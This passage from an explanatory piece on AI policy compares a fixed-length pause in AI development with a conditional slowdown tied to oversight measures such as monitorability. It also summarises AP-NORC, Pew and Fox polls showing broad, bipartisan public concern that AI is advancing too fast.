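This example assumes the danger is fixed, but the main argument for a pause is that researchers could use the time to reduce it. If they halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the risk over the following decade would fall from about 10% to 5%. If they learned nothing, the pause would only postpone the danger. Some safety research also needs the most capable models. Companies could also keep buying chips during a pause, then advance very quickly when it ended.

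Competition also makes it harder to pause, and Anthropic cited it as a reason for dropping its own promise to do so. If countries agreed to pause together, inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, but they would have trouble detecting a better training method that runs on fewer chips.

A conditional slowdown seems easier to defend than a pause of fixed length. Regulators could stop a developer from giving a model more autonomy whenever a measure of oversight, such as monitorability, fell below an agreed level. They would lift the restriction once the developer showed that another safeguard worked. Developers that preserved oversight would not be delayed, and the others would have a reason to restore it. The policy requires a measure that companies can't easily game, and competing countries would have to adopt the policy too.

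### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted in late September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

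About 8 in 10 respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

Other polls had broadly similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view in February. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Only 19% chose "about the right pace", compared with 27% in AP-NORC's poll, so some people who seem content with the pace may have no opinion. But the polls were seven months apart, so views may also have changed.

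These results support the claim that concern about AI is widespread and crosses party lines. A politician who proposes stronger oversight isn't defying public opinion. But a poll can't determine whether AI really is developing too fast for people to control.

The answers also don't show what people would give up. Someone who says "too fast" may want a six-month pause, better protection for workers or fewer chatbots, and may change their mind if a pause would delay a treatment they need. "Human control" is just as vague, since Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted it but went to court over who should have it.

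The public is also divided about who should act. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, but they split almost evenly over whether the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it.
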